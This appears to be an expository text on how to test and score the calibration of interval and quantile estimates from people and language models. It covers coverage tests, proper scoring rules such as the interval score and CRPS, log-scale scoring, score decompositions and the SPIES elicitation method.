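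Studies of self-ranking come less close to testing overplacement. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) inferred rankings from a game in which a lower guess implies that the model considers its opponents more rational. By this measure, 21 of 28 models ranked AI opponents far above humans, and opponents "like you" slightly above other AIs. For 13 of the 21, the typical guess was the same against opponents "like you" as against other AIs. The experiment did not measure how rationally any of the opponents played, so the ranking may be correct.

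A model can prefer itself to other systems without expecting to score higher than they do. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI systems. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o sorted 94% of the words in ChatGPT's favour over Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it did so for only 0.2%, and with no identity given it showed no clear preference. The study did not measure expected scores, but it is relevant to how researchers ask about them. Some models did not know which model they were unless told, so a question about "your" score may not refer to the system that takes the test.

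## Testing whether credible intervals contain the truth often enough

To test for overprecision, an evaluator asks for a lower and an upper bound on each of many quantities, at a nominal level such as 90%. The evaluator then compares that level with coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, call a judge overconfident if coverage is below the nominal level and underconfident if it is above. Unlike item confidence, an interval lets the judge express any amount of uncertainty about a quantity.

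### How often people's intervals contain the truth

Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, describe experiments they first wrote up in 1969. They asked Harvard business students for quantiles of ten unknown quantities, such as the share of first-year students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. The range between a student's 25% and 75% quantiles should contain the truth half the time, but only about a third of these ranges did. One subgroup also gave 1% and 99% quantiles, which bound a 98% interval, and 54% of those intervals contained the truth. Another subgroup gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles. Its intervals should have missed the truth a tenth as often, but they missed 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the first subgroup.

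Alpert and Raiffa then showed other students how badly they had done and told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractiles are quantiles). In two groups, this raised the coverage of 98% intervals from 61% to 77%, still far too low.

Most later studies used 90% intervals. Haran, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, reports that about half of these intervals contained the truth in *Overconfidence*, by Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). Soll and Klayman (2004) also found coverage far below the nominal level. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put typical coverage at 30% to 60%. They told their participants to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but the participants missed about 24.

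Good data doesn't necessarily help people set accurate intervals. Brown (1973) gave people years of past figures for each quantity he asked about, but 42% of their 98% intervals still missed the true value. On 11 of his 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest past figure would have contained it.

Low coverage is common in people, but some professionals do much better. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, weather forecasters' 75% intervals contained the truth 73% and 79% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a study of auditors whose 98% intervals contained it 93% of the time, although the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

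### Separating a real shortfall from bad luck

A calibrated judge will sometimes miss more often than the nominal level implies. The exact binomial test gives the probability of doing at least that badly by chance. If N is the number of questions, k the number of hits and p the nominal level:

Probability of k or fewer hits = sum over i from 0 to k of [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

If a calibrated judge gives ten 90% intervals, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer contain the truth and a 1.3% chance that six or fewer do. By the usual 5% standard, six hits out of ten would be evidence of overprecision, but seven would not.

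With larger samples, the standard error gives a quick check. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about future events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model's coverage was 79.1%, which is 791 hits in 1,000. For a calibrated judge, the standard error would be

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

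The shortfall is 10.9 points, or about 11.5 standard errors. The exact test puts the probability of so few hits at around 10⁻²⁴.

A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the results are at the nominal level and at the observed coverage, c = k/N:

LR = 2 × [k × ln(c / p) + (N − k) × ln((1 − c) / (1 − p))]

In large samples, a calibrated judge's LR exceeds 3.84 about one time in 20, and here it is 104. The test detects coverage that is too high or too low, and an evaluator can extend it to check whether coverage differs between two groups of questions.

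These tests don't measure how large the problem is, so the evaluator should also report a confidence interval for the coverage. The Wilson interval contains every coverage rate that the standard-error test would not reject, and for this model it runs from 76.5% to 81.5%. It is safer than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors at the observed rate, which fails when coverage is near 100%. After 50 hits in 50 questions, the simpler method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

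### How many questions a test needs

A few questions are enough to detect gross overprecision. If a judge's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, eight questions give an 86% chance of finding a significant shortfall with a one-sided test. Detecting smaller errors takes far more questions. For an 80% chance of detection, an evaluator needs about 70 questions if the intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, 250 if they contain it 85% of the time, and almost 1,500 if they contain it 88% of the time.

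Intervals at very high levels are harder to test because calibrated judges rarely miss. With 50 questions at the 99% level, a calibrated judge averages half a miss, with a 61% chance of no misses, a 31% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more. It would take at least three misses to be significant at the 5% level. A judge with a true coverage of 95%, who misses five times as often as it should, would still pass 54% of the time.

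Even a perfect result on 50 questions is compatible with true coverage as low as 94%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, a judge would need 299 hits in a row. An evaluator with only 50 questions would learn more from 50% or 80% intervals, although good coverage at those levels doesn't guarantee good coverage in the tails.

### Questions that share a topic or a source

The tests above assume that a hit on one question says nothing about the next, which is often false. If five questions concern one company's results, a single surprise can push all five answers outside their intervals. With groups of m questions, and a correlation of r between hits in the same group, the variance of the coverage rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

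Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

If the 1,000 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect would be 2.8, and the test would be only as informative as one with about 357 independent questions. The standard error would rise from 0.95 to 1.59 points, and the shortfall would be 6.9 standard errors. Even if every group of ten hit or missed together, the shortfall would still be 3.6 standard errors. Such clustering can't explain this result, but it could easily explain a shortfall of two or three standard errors calculated as if the questions were independent. When the correlation is unknown, the evaluator can bootstrap whole groups instead of single questions.

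An evaluator learns less from many answers to the same question, like repeated attempts at one task, than from the same number of answers to different questions. One part of Alpert and Raiffa's data contained 880 sets of quantiles, but they all concerned the same ten quantities. If most students shared a mistaken idea about one quantity, their intervals for it would have missed the true value together.

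### Misplaced centres and narrow widths

An interval misses if the truth is more than half the interval's width from its centre. For example, an interval from 100 to 140 misses if the truth is more than 20 away from 120. Coverage measures how often intervals miss, but it doesn't show whether the judge should have moved an interval or widened it.

McKenzie and colleagues showed how these two faults can hide a difference between judges. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals about both the university and the technology industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' coverage was 44% and the novices' was 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts' intervals were better centred, which raised their coverage,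 but they were also narrower, which lowered it by nearly as much. Another 136 students, asked to predict these results, expected the experts' coverage to be 75%.

Soll and Klayman separated the faults by comparing the average error implied by people's intervals with their actual average error. If a judge's belief distribution is normal, the expected distance between the truth and the centre is about 0.24 times the width of the 90% interval. An interval from 100 to 140 therefore implies an average error of 9.7. If the actual error over many such intervals averages 19.4, the ratio of implied to actual error is 0.5, and the intervals are half as wide as they should be. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the evaluator should use a logarithmic scale, on which the middle of a range from 10 to 1,000 is 100 rather than 505.

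The ratio helps because coverage can be low even when the average width is right. If a judge makes some intervals much too narrow and others much too wide, the narrow ones cause many extra misses, and the wide ones can't make up for them because coverage cannot exceed 100%. Soll and Klayman found that such variation accounted for some of people's low coverage, but that the main cause was intervals that were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as needed.

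The table shows three invented judges whose 90% intervals each contain the truth about 79% of the time. Their errors are normally distributed, and the second judge's errors also include a constant bias.

| Fault | Coverage | Truth above interval | Truth below interval | Implied error / actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every interval has 76% of the necessary width | 79.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.76 |
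| Every centre is 0.8 standard deviations too low | 79.4% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| Half the intervals have 50% of the necessary width and half have 150% | 78.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 1.00 |

A calibrated judge's 90% intervals should miss about 5% of the time on each side. The second judge's misses are nearly all on one side, so moving its intervals upwards would restore 90% coverage without widening them. The third judge's average width is right, but it needs to vary its widths less. Only the first judge needs to widen all its intervals. An evaluator can tell the three apart by reporting the misses on each side and the error ratio along with coverage.

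Low coverage still indicates overprecision when it results from random errors in where intervals are centred. Judges rarely know where the centre should be, and they should widen their intervals to allow for this. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023), people estimated quantities such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Their distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, but were still overprecise because people hadn't widened them enough to allow for their uncertainty about where the real ones lay.

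Suppose commutes in a city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a judge's guess at the average is typically off by 10 minutes. The judge's error in predicting a single commute then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 minutes. A judge that accounts for the variation in commutes but not for the error in its own guess will give a 90% interval of ±16 minutes, which will contain the actual commute only about 75% of the time. A calibrated interval would be about ±23 minutes.

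### Coverage by difficulty, topic and size

A judge can also reach the right overall coverage through errors that cancel out. If its 90% intervals contain the truth for all 50 easy questions and 40 of 50 hard ones, its coverage is 90%. But its intervals are probably too wide on the easy questions and too narrow on the hard ones, where users are most likely to rely on them. Park and Budescu note that pooling different questions has led some researchers to doubt whether overconfidence is real.

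Coverage can depend heavily on the mix of questions. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's ten questions asked about the preferences of the students taking part, and 58% of the 50% intervals for these two contained the truth, compared with about a third over all ten. Coverage also depends on how far ahead people are predicting. In a simulated factory run by Pickhardt and Wallace, students' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time for events one day ahead, 76% for two days and 68% for three. The students did not widen their intervals enough as their information got worse.

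Splitting the questions into groups reduces the sample in each group. Qin and Andriushchenko sorted their questions into eight domains, the smallest of which, education, had 55. For that domain, the standard error of coverage at the 90% level is 4 percentage points. An evaluator who tests eight independent domains at the 5% level has about a one in three chance of finding a "significant" problem in a perfectly calibrated judge. It is therefore better to choose the groups in advance and apply a stricter standard to each.

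The evaluator must also sort questions by something known before the answer is. Sorting by the true value produces lower coverage for large values even in calibrated judges, because it picks out the questions on which the truth turned out to be surprisingly large. Qin and Andriushchenko report this kind of pattern and conclude that models have trouble with scale. Most models' coverage was above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues likewise suspect that their students did badly on technology questions because many of the answers were in the billions.

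Suppose a judge knows only that the answers to a set of questions centre on 1,000 and vary by a factor of ten for each standard deviation. Its calibrated 90% interval for every question runs from about 23 to 44,000. If the questions are grouped by true value, coverage is zero for values over 100,000 and 100% for those between 100 and 10,000, even though the judge is calibrated. Grouping them by the judge's median estimate avoids this problem.

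Sorting intervals by the number of searches a model made is also legitimate, because the model finishes searching before it gives its interval. In Qin and Andriushchenko's data, coverage fell from about 86% after one search step to 65% after five. They think the models searched longer on harder questions. If so, the models detected the difficulty but did not widen their intervals enough.

### Wrong answer keys

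An interval can contain the truth and still count as a miss because the evaluator's recorded answer is wrong. If a share e of the recorded answers is wrong, and a wrong answer falls inside the interval with probability w, a calibrated judge's measured coverage will on average be

Expected coverage = (1 − e) × nominal level + e × w

If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong and none of those fall inside the intervals, calibrated 90% intervals will have a measured coverage of 85.5%. A judge could get higher coverage only by making its intervals wider than its beliefs justify. QuantSightBench took its answers from news articles, and published figures such as death tolls or budget estimates may later change. But at least 12% of the answers would have to be wrong for errors in the key to explain the best model's whole shortfall.

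Errors in the answer key distort measured coverage more at high nominal levels. If 2% of the answers are wrong, calibrated 99% intervals will show coverage of about 97%. On 1,000 questions, that shortfall is more than six standard errors, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that a calibrated judge was overprecise. To test 99% intervals, the evaluator therefore needs a key with an error rate well below 1%.

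Rechecking only the reference answers that fell outside the judge's intervals biases the measured hit rate upwards, because it can turn a false miss into a hit but can't catch a wrong answer that happened to fall inside an interval. The evaluator should recheck all the answers, or a random sample that includes hits, and the person doing so shouldn't see the judge's intervals.

The evaluator should decide how to treat unusable responses before seeing the results, and report how many there were. Of the 5,400 intervals that McKenzie and colleagues requested, 240 were unusable, mostly because people gave a quantity when the question asked for a percentage, or the reverse. Counting these as misses would have lowered overall coverage from about 40% to 38%.

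### Intervals that are too wide to be useful

A judge can also achieve the right coverage without knowing anything. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. A judge could therefore reach exactly 90% coverage by giving infinite intervals on nine questions out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the tenth. Its intervals would be worthless, but it would pass every test of overall coverage.

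People who use intervals care about their width as well as their coverage. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide interval contains the price, but many buyers would have found the narrow one more useful. Rewarding only coverage would favour the wide interval, while a single number would do best if only narrowness counted. The interval score accounts for both by adding a penalty for each miss to the interval's width.

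## Scoring quantiles and intervals so that honesty pays

A scoring rule can reward a judge for reporting something other than what it believes. For example, rewarding only coverage encourages infinitely wide intervals, while rewarding only narrowness encourages single numbers. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the judge's true belief, with the expectation taken over the judge's own belief distribution. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

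A scoring rule can penalize both width and misses and still not be proper. Suppose an evaluator penalizes a judge by the width of its 90% interval, plus a fixed 10 points for a miss. If the judge's belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the interval with the lowest expected penalty holds 90.4% of its probability, which is almost honest. If the standard deviation is 4, an honest interval is 13.2 wide and misses one time in ten, so its expected penalty is 14.2. A single number has no width and always misses, so its penalty is only 10, and the less certain judge scores best by pretending to be certain.

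Gneiting and Raftery show a similar failure in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts in which the uncertainty changed from one step to the next. One set of 95% intervals came from the true distribution at each step. Another had the smallest average width that still gave 95% coverage overall. Both covered the truth 95% of the time, and the second was narrower on average (3.79 against 4.00). An evaluator who looked only at coverage and average width would have preferred the second set, even though its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Its interval score, which is proper, was 11% worse.

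### The pinball loss

The interval score is built from a penalty for single quantiles, the pinball loss. Let q be the stated quantile, τ its level (0.95 for a 95% quantile) and y the true value:

Loss = τ × (y − q) if the truth is above q

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the truth is below q

The guesser's 95% quantile for the length of the Nile was 8,000 kilometres, which is 1,350 kilometres above the true figure of about 6,650. Her loss is 0.05 × 1,350 = 67.5. If the river had been 1,350 kilometres longer than her quantile, her loss would have been 0.95 × 1,350 = 1,282.5, or 19 times as much. These unequal penalties make it worth setting the quantile high enough that the truth should exceed it only one time in 20.

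To see why, let F(q) be the probability that the truth is below q, and raise q by a small step d. With probability F(q), the truth is below q and the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q), the truth is above q and the loss falls by τd. On average, the loss changes by

d × [(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q))] = d × (F(q) − τ)

Raising q therefore lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ. The expected loss is lowest when F(q) = τ, which means q is the true τ quantile.

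At the median, where τ is 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Some papers double the loss at every level to remove this factor, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

Researchers also use the pinball loss for training. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained small networks to predict seven quantiles of a language model's next number from its internal activity, before it had written any digits. They compared these quantiles with numbers repeatedly sampled from the model. The quantiles therefore describe the spread of the model's answers, and the loss doesn't measure whether that spread matches the model's errors.

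### The interval score

An interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile, l, to the 1 − α/2 quantile, u. Its score is

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth is outside)

For 90% intervals, α is 0.10, so each unit by which the interval misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Suppose the two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000, are 90% intervals. If the house sells for $525,000, the narrow interval scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000 and the wide one scores 600,000. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval does better even though it misses. The wide one would do better if the price were above $548,000.

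The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. If the truth is inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If the truth is below l, the losses are

(1 − α/2)(l − y) + (α/2)(u − y) = (l − y) + (α/2)(u − l)

Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus 2/α times the miss. The same argument works when the truth is above u. Since the true quantile minimises each expected pinball loss, the true 5% and 95% quantiles minimise the expected interval score.

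This makes the optimal 90% interval the one with a 5% chance of a miss on each side. A judge whose beliefs are lopsided may give a different one. Suppose a developer expects a repair to take 10 days on average, and his belief follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are most likely but very long ones are possible. The shortest range that holds 90% of his probability runs from 0 to 23.0 days, while the range with equal tails runs from 0.5 to 30.0. The shorter range has the worse expected score, 43.0 against 39.7, so he would lose points by giving it even if his belief were accurate.

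Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for the classes of distributions that matter in practice, no scoring rule makes the shortest interval the unique best report. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the interval score is essentially the only choice for equal-tailed intervals. An evaluator should therefore ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles, or tell the model to leave a 5% chance on each side, not just ask for a 90% interval.

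### One score for different errors

The score punishes intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are too wide. Suppose the truth follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a judge gives 90% intervals from −h to h. With φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ for the share of the distribution below a point, the average score is

2h + 40 × [φ(h) − h × (1 − Φ(h))]

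The first term is the width and the second the average penalty for misses.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 68.3% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| −1.645 to 1.645 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |
| Correct width, centre 0.8 too low | 79.4% | 3.29 | 2.27 | 5.56 |

The honest interval has the best score, but a bad score doesn't show whether the judge was too cautious or too sure. Intervals with a half-width of 3 are much too wide and score about 6.0 on average. Intervals with a half-width of 0.86 get about the same average score, even though they are much too narrow and contain the truth only 61% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to report coverage alongside the score.

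Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend splitting the average score into the width of the intervals, the penalties for results below them and the penalties for results above them. If most of the penalties are on one side, that suggests the intervals are centred too high or too low, as in the table's last row. Their example shows why coverage can't replace the score either. In forecasts for the 2016–2017 American flu season, one model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the results and another's contained all of them. The second model's coverage was further from 80%, but it scored better because its intervals were about as narrow and never missed.

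### From several quantiles to the whole distribution

A single interval tests only two points of a belief distribution. Evaluators who have more quantiles can average the doubled pinball losses over all of them. With many evenly spaced levels, this average approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole distribution with the truth:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

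Here F(x) is the probability the judge gives to values up to x, y is the true value, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

When only whole numbers are possible, the integral becomes a sum. The student who gave 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to quiz scores from 3 to 7 had cumulative probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. If she scores 3, her CRPS is 0.9² + 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 1.4 points. If she scores 5, it is 0.2. If she had been certain of a 5, her CRPS would have been 2 for a score of 3 and 0 for a score of 5, the same as her absolute error. The CRPS is thus a version of the absolute error for judges who state their uncertainty, and it has the same units as the quantity they are predicting.

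A couple of dozen quantiles are usually enough to approximate the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 flu models with 23 quantiles, and the scores agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, uses 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) computes the CRPS from whatever quantiles are available.

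The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is not very sensitive to overprecision. If a judge's belief is normal and correctly centred but has half the standard deviation it should, the judge's 90% intervals will contain the truth only 59% of the time. The judge's interval score at the 90% level will be 52% worse than a calibrated judge's, but its CRPS will be only 8% worse. Averaging over all quantiles gives most of the weight to the middle of the distribution, where overprecision worsens the score only slightly. An evaluator interested in overprecision should therefore report scores for the outer quantiles separately.

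The logarithmic score penalizes thin tails much more heavily. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the judge assigned to the actual outcome, so a judge that assigned it zero receives an infinite penalty. Two of the 26 flu models had fairly good CRPS values but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores because their distributions were too narrow.

The two kinds of score can also rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a week in which the count turned out to be 190. The first had mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the second was sharper, with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 a higher probability. The second does better on the score based on 23 quantiles, where lower is better, with 88.9 against 105.3, because its quantiles were closer to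 190 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). The second forecast would have been more useful to somebody planning hospital beds. The logarithmic score also can't be computed from a few quantiles without assumptions about the tails, so tests that collect only intervals rarely use it.

### Questions on different scales

The interval score and the CRPS are in the units of the quantity, so large quantities dominate an average. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 900,000 to 1,100,000 for a quantity that turns out to be 1,000,000, and 2 to 3 for one that turns out to be 10. The first answer is good and the second is terrible, but their interval scores are 200,000 and 141, where lower is better. Even a perfect second answer would improve the average by less than 0.1%.

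Taking logarithms of the bounds and the truth before scoring solves this problem. The log interval score is

ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(l/y) if the truth is below the interval

ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(y/u) if the truth is above it

and just ln(u/l) if the truth is inside. It depends only on ratios, so multiplying all three numbers by 1,000 changes nothing. The good answer now scores 0.20 and the terrible one 24.5. Qin and Andriushchenko average this score over the questions in their benchmark. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, get the same effect by asking for answers as powers of ten.

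Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring keeps the score proper, because the logarithm of a 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithm. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that taking the logarithm of the score itself makes it improper, and in their simulation this favoured overconfident models. The logarithm of a score near zero is a large negative number, so a few lucky, very narrow forecasts can outweigh many bad misses.

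Logarithms fail for zero and negative values. A 90% interval for deaths in a small outbreak might run from 0 to 12, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the interval would be infinitely wide on the log scale. A company's profit or a change in temperature may be negative, and then the logarithm doesn't exist. For counts, evaluators often add a small number a to every value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues show that the choice of a affects the results. In their data on COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations, a value of 0.001 gave the smallest places the most weight, while a very large value had almost the same effect as using no logarithm. They chose 1, which makes little difference to values above 5.

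For quantities that can be negative, one can instead divide by a number fixed in advance, such as last year's value or the usual size of yearly changes, and the score stays proper. Dividing by the true value generally makes the score improper. Dropping questions whose answers turn out to be zero causes a similar problem, because the judge then has no reason to allow for zero.

The choice of scale can also change which forecaster scores better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example in which the CRPS ranks one forecaster higher for wind speed and another higher for wind power, which is proportional to the cube of wind speed, even though the forecasts are the same. The logarithmic score ranks them the same on either scale. In Bosse and colleagues' data, switching to a log scale changed the models' ranking. It penalized models more for missing the start of a rise in cases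 and less for missing a peak. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they see the scores.

### Separating calibration from knowledge

A judge can get a good score by knowing a lot or by being well calibrated, and some questions are easier than others. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, set out a general way to separate these influences, which also works for quantiles:

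Average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The evaluator computes three average pinball losses. The first is for the judge's quantiles as stated. The second is for the same quantiles after recalibration with the formula that best corrects them. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) use a straight line, a + b × (stated quantile), and choose a and b to minimise the pinball loss. The third is for a reference judge who gives the same number for every question, the one with the lowest average loss.

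- Miscalibration is the first loss minus the second, the amount that recalibration saves.
- Discrimination is the third minus the second, the advantage of the judge's knowledge over a constant answer.
- Uncertainty is the third loss, which measures how hard the questions are and is the same for every judge.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied this to three methods of forecasting the 1% quantile of daily returns on a US stock index future from 2008 to 2022. This quantile is a loss so large that only one day in 100 should be worse. HAR uses price movements within each day, GARCH is a standard model of changing volatility, and historical simulation uses the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days as its forecast.

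| Method | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

Ranking the methods by calibration reverses their ranking by score. A standard calibration test rejected HAR and GARCH but not historical simulation, which reacts slowly to a crisis. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests may therefore reject the best forecasts and accept the worst.

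The split can also reveal differences that don't show in the total score. In surveys of American inflation forecasts, professionals usually score better than consumers, but the difference is typically not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) splits the squared errors of weather forecasts in the same way.

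An evaluator using this on language models has to check whether recalibration widens the intervals, because miscalibration covers every kind of correctable error, including quantiles that are all too high. The reference judge is also too easy to beat on a mixed set of questions, because a model that knows only that national budgets are larger than death tolls would appear to discriminate well.

### Good scores from overprecise judges

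An overprecise judge can still score better than a calibrated one if its estimates are more accurate. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and its 90% intervals extend only 0.6 on either side of its estimate. They contain the truth 45% of the time and score 7.95 on average, where lower is better. Another model's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and its 90% intervals extend 3.29 on either side, the correct distance for errors of that size. They contain the truth 90% of the time but have a worse average score of 8.25.

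The ranking is reasonable for someone who must use the intervals unadjusted and whose losses resemble the score. But the total score does not measure overprecision. A better measure is how much the score improves when the evaluator corrects the widths. The evaluator finds the correction on one set of questions and tests it on another. In this example, the first model's score would fall from 7.95 to 4.13 and the second's would not change. Epstein and colleagues made this kind of correction by adding a margin, calculated from other questions, to both ends of each interval.

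The same ambiguity arises when developers use a proper score as a reward in training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages it to guess when it is unsure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that also has the model state its confidence and penalises that confidence using the Brier score, a proper score. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their log interval score as a reward for numerical forecasts. An improving score during such training would not prove that the model had become less overprecise, because the score can also improve if the model's errors shrink and its intervals stay too narrow by the same proportion.

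## Asking for the whole distribution instead of two bounds

People's 90% intervals often contain the truth only about half the time. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people's own confidence in these intervals could be 50% or lower. The intervals were about equally wide whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, so people were much more overconfident at the 90% level than at the 50% level.

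A judge can report the same belief distribution by giving a 90% interval or by estimating how likely a given interval is to contain the truth, and a coherent judge's answers would agree. Psychologists call disagreement between the two answers format dependence. It complicates measuring overprecision, because a narrow interval may result from how the question was asked rather than from the judge's belief.

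### Producing intervals and judging them

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, compared producing intervals with judging them. Twenty students gave 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188. Another 20 saw these intervals and stated the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group was overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the first. When the second group then produced intervals for the same countries, it became about as overconfident as the first. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, report that judging intervals instead of producing them "almost abolished" overconfidence.

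Hansson and colleagues explain the difference by the small number of examples people can recall. Suppose someone who doesn't know the population of Burma thinks of three other Asian countries and gives the range from the smallest to the largest as her 100% interval. Each of the four countries is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so half the time Burma will be one of the two and fall outside her interval. Suppose somebody else estimates the chance that her interval contains Burma's population by recalling three different countries. On average, half of them will lie inside it, so his average answer will be 50%, which is correct. Both use the same kind of evidence, but she forgets that a small sample usually misses the extremes.

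This account predicts almost no overconfidence in people who judge intervals, so it doesn't explain the remaining 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups recalled some of the same countries. Their students also gave wider intervals at higher levels of confidence, unlike Teigen and Jørgensen's participants, so people don't always ignore the stated level.

Winman and colleagues based a method on the finding. The judge states the probability that an interval contains the truth, and the experimenter widens or narrows the interval until the stated probability reaches the target level. The resulting intervals were less overprecise, but people went back to narrow ones as soon as they had to produce intervals themselves.

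### How SPIES works

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed asking for the whole distribution. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), the evaluator divides the full range of possible answers into bins, and the judge gives each bin a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone guessing the length of the Nile might answer as follows:

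| Length in kilometres | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Below 4,000 | 2% |
| 4,000–5,000 | 8% |
| 5,000–6,000 | 25% |
| 6,000–7,000 | 35% |
| 7,000–8,000 | 20% |
| 8,000–9,000 | 7% |
| Above 9,000 | 3% |

A program then works out a 90% interval:

1. It starts with the likeliest bin, 6,000–7,000, which holds 35%.
2. It keeps adding the likelier of the two neighbouring bins. Adding 5,000–6,000 brings the total to 60%, 7,000–8,000 brings it to 80%, and 4,000–5,000 brings it to 88%.
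3. The likelier neighbour is now 8,000–9,000, but adding all of its 7% would take the total past 90%. The program needs only 2 of the 7 points, so it adds two-sevenths of the bin, or 286 kilometres.

The interval runs from 4,000 to 8,286 kilometres. The last step assumes that probability is spread evenly within a bin. The evaluator can use the same answers to get an interval at any other level, such as the 50% interval, which runs from 5,400 to 7,000 kilometres.

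This procedure selects a short interval, which may have unequal tails. In the example, 2% of the probability lies below the interval and 8% lies above it. The interval score rewards equal tails, so an evaluator who uses it should instead take the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are 4,375 and 8,714 kilometres.

### Three experiments with SPIES

In all three of Haran and colleagues' experiments, intervals calculated from SPIES contained the truth more often than intervals that people gave directly.

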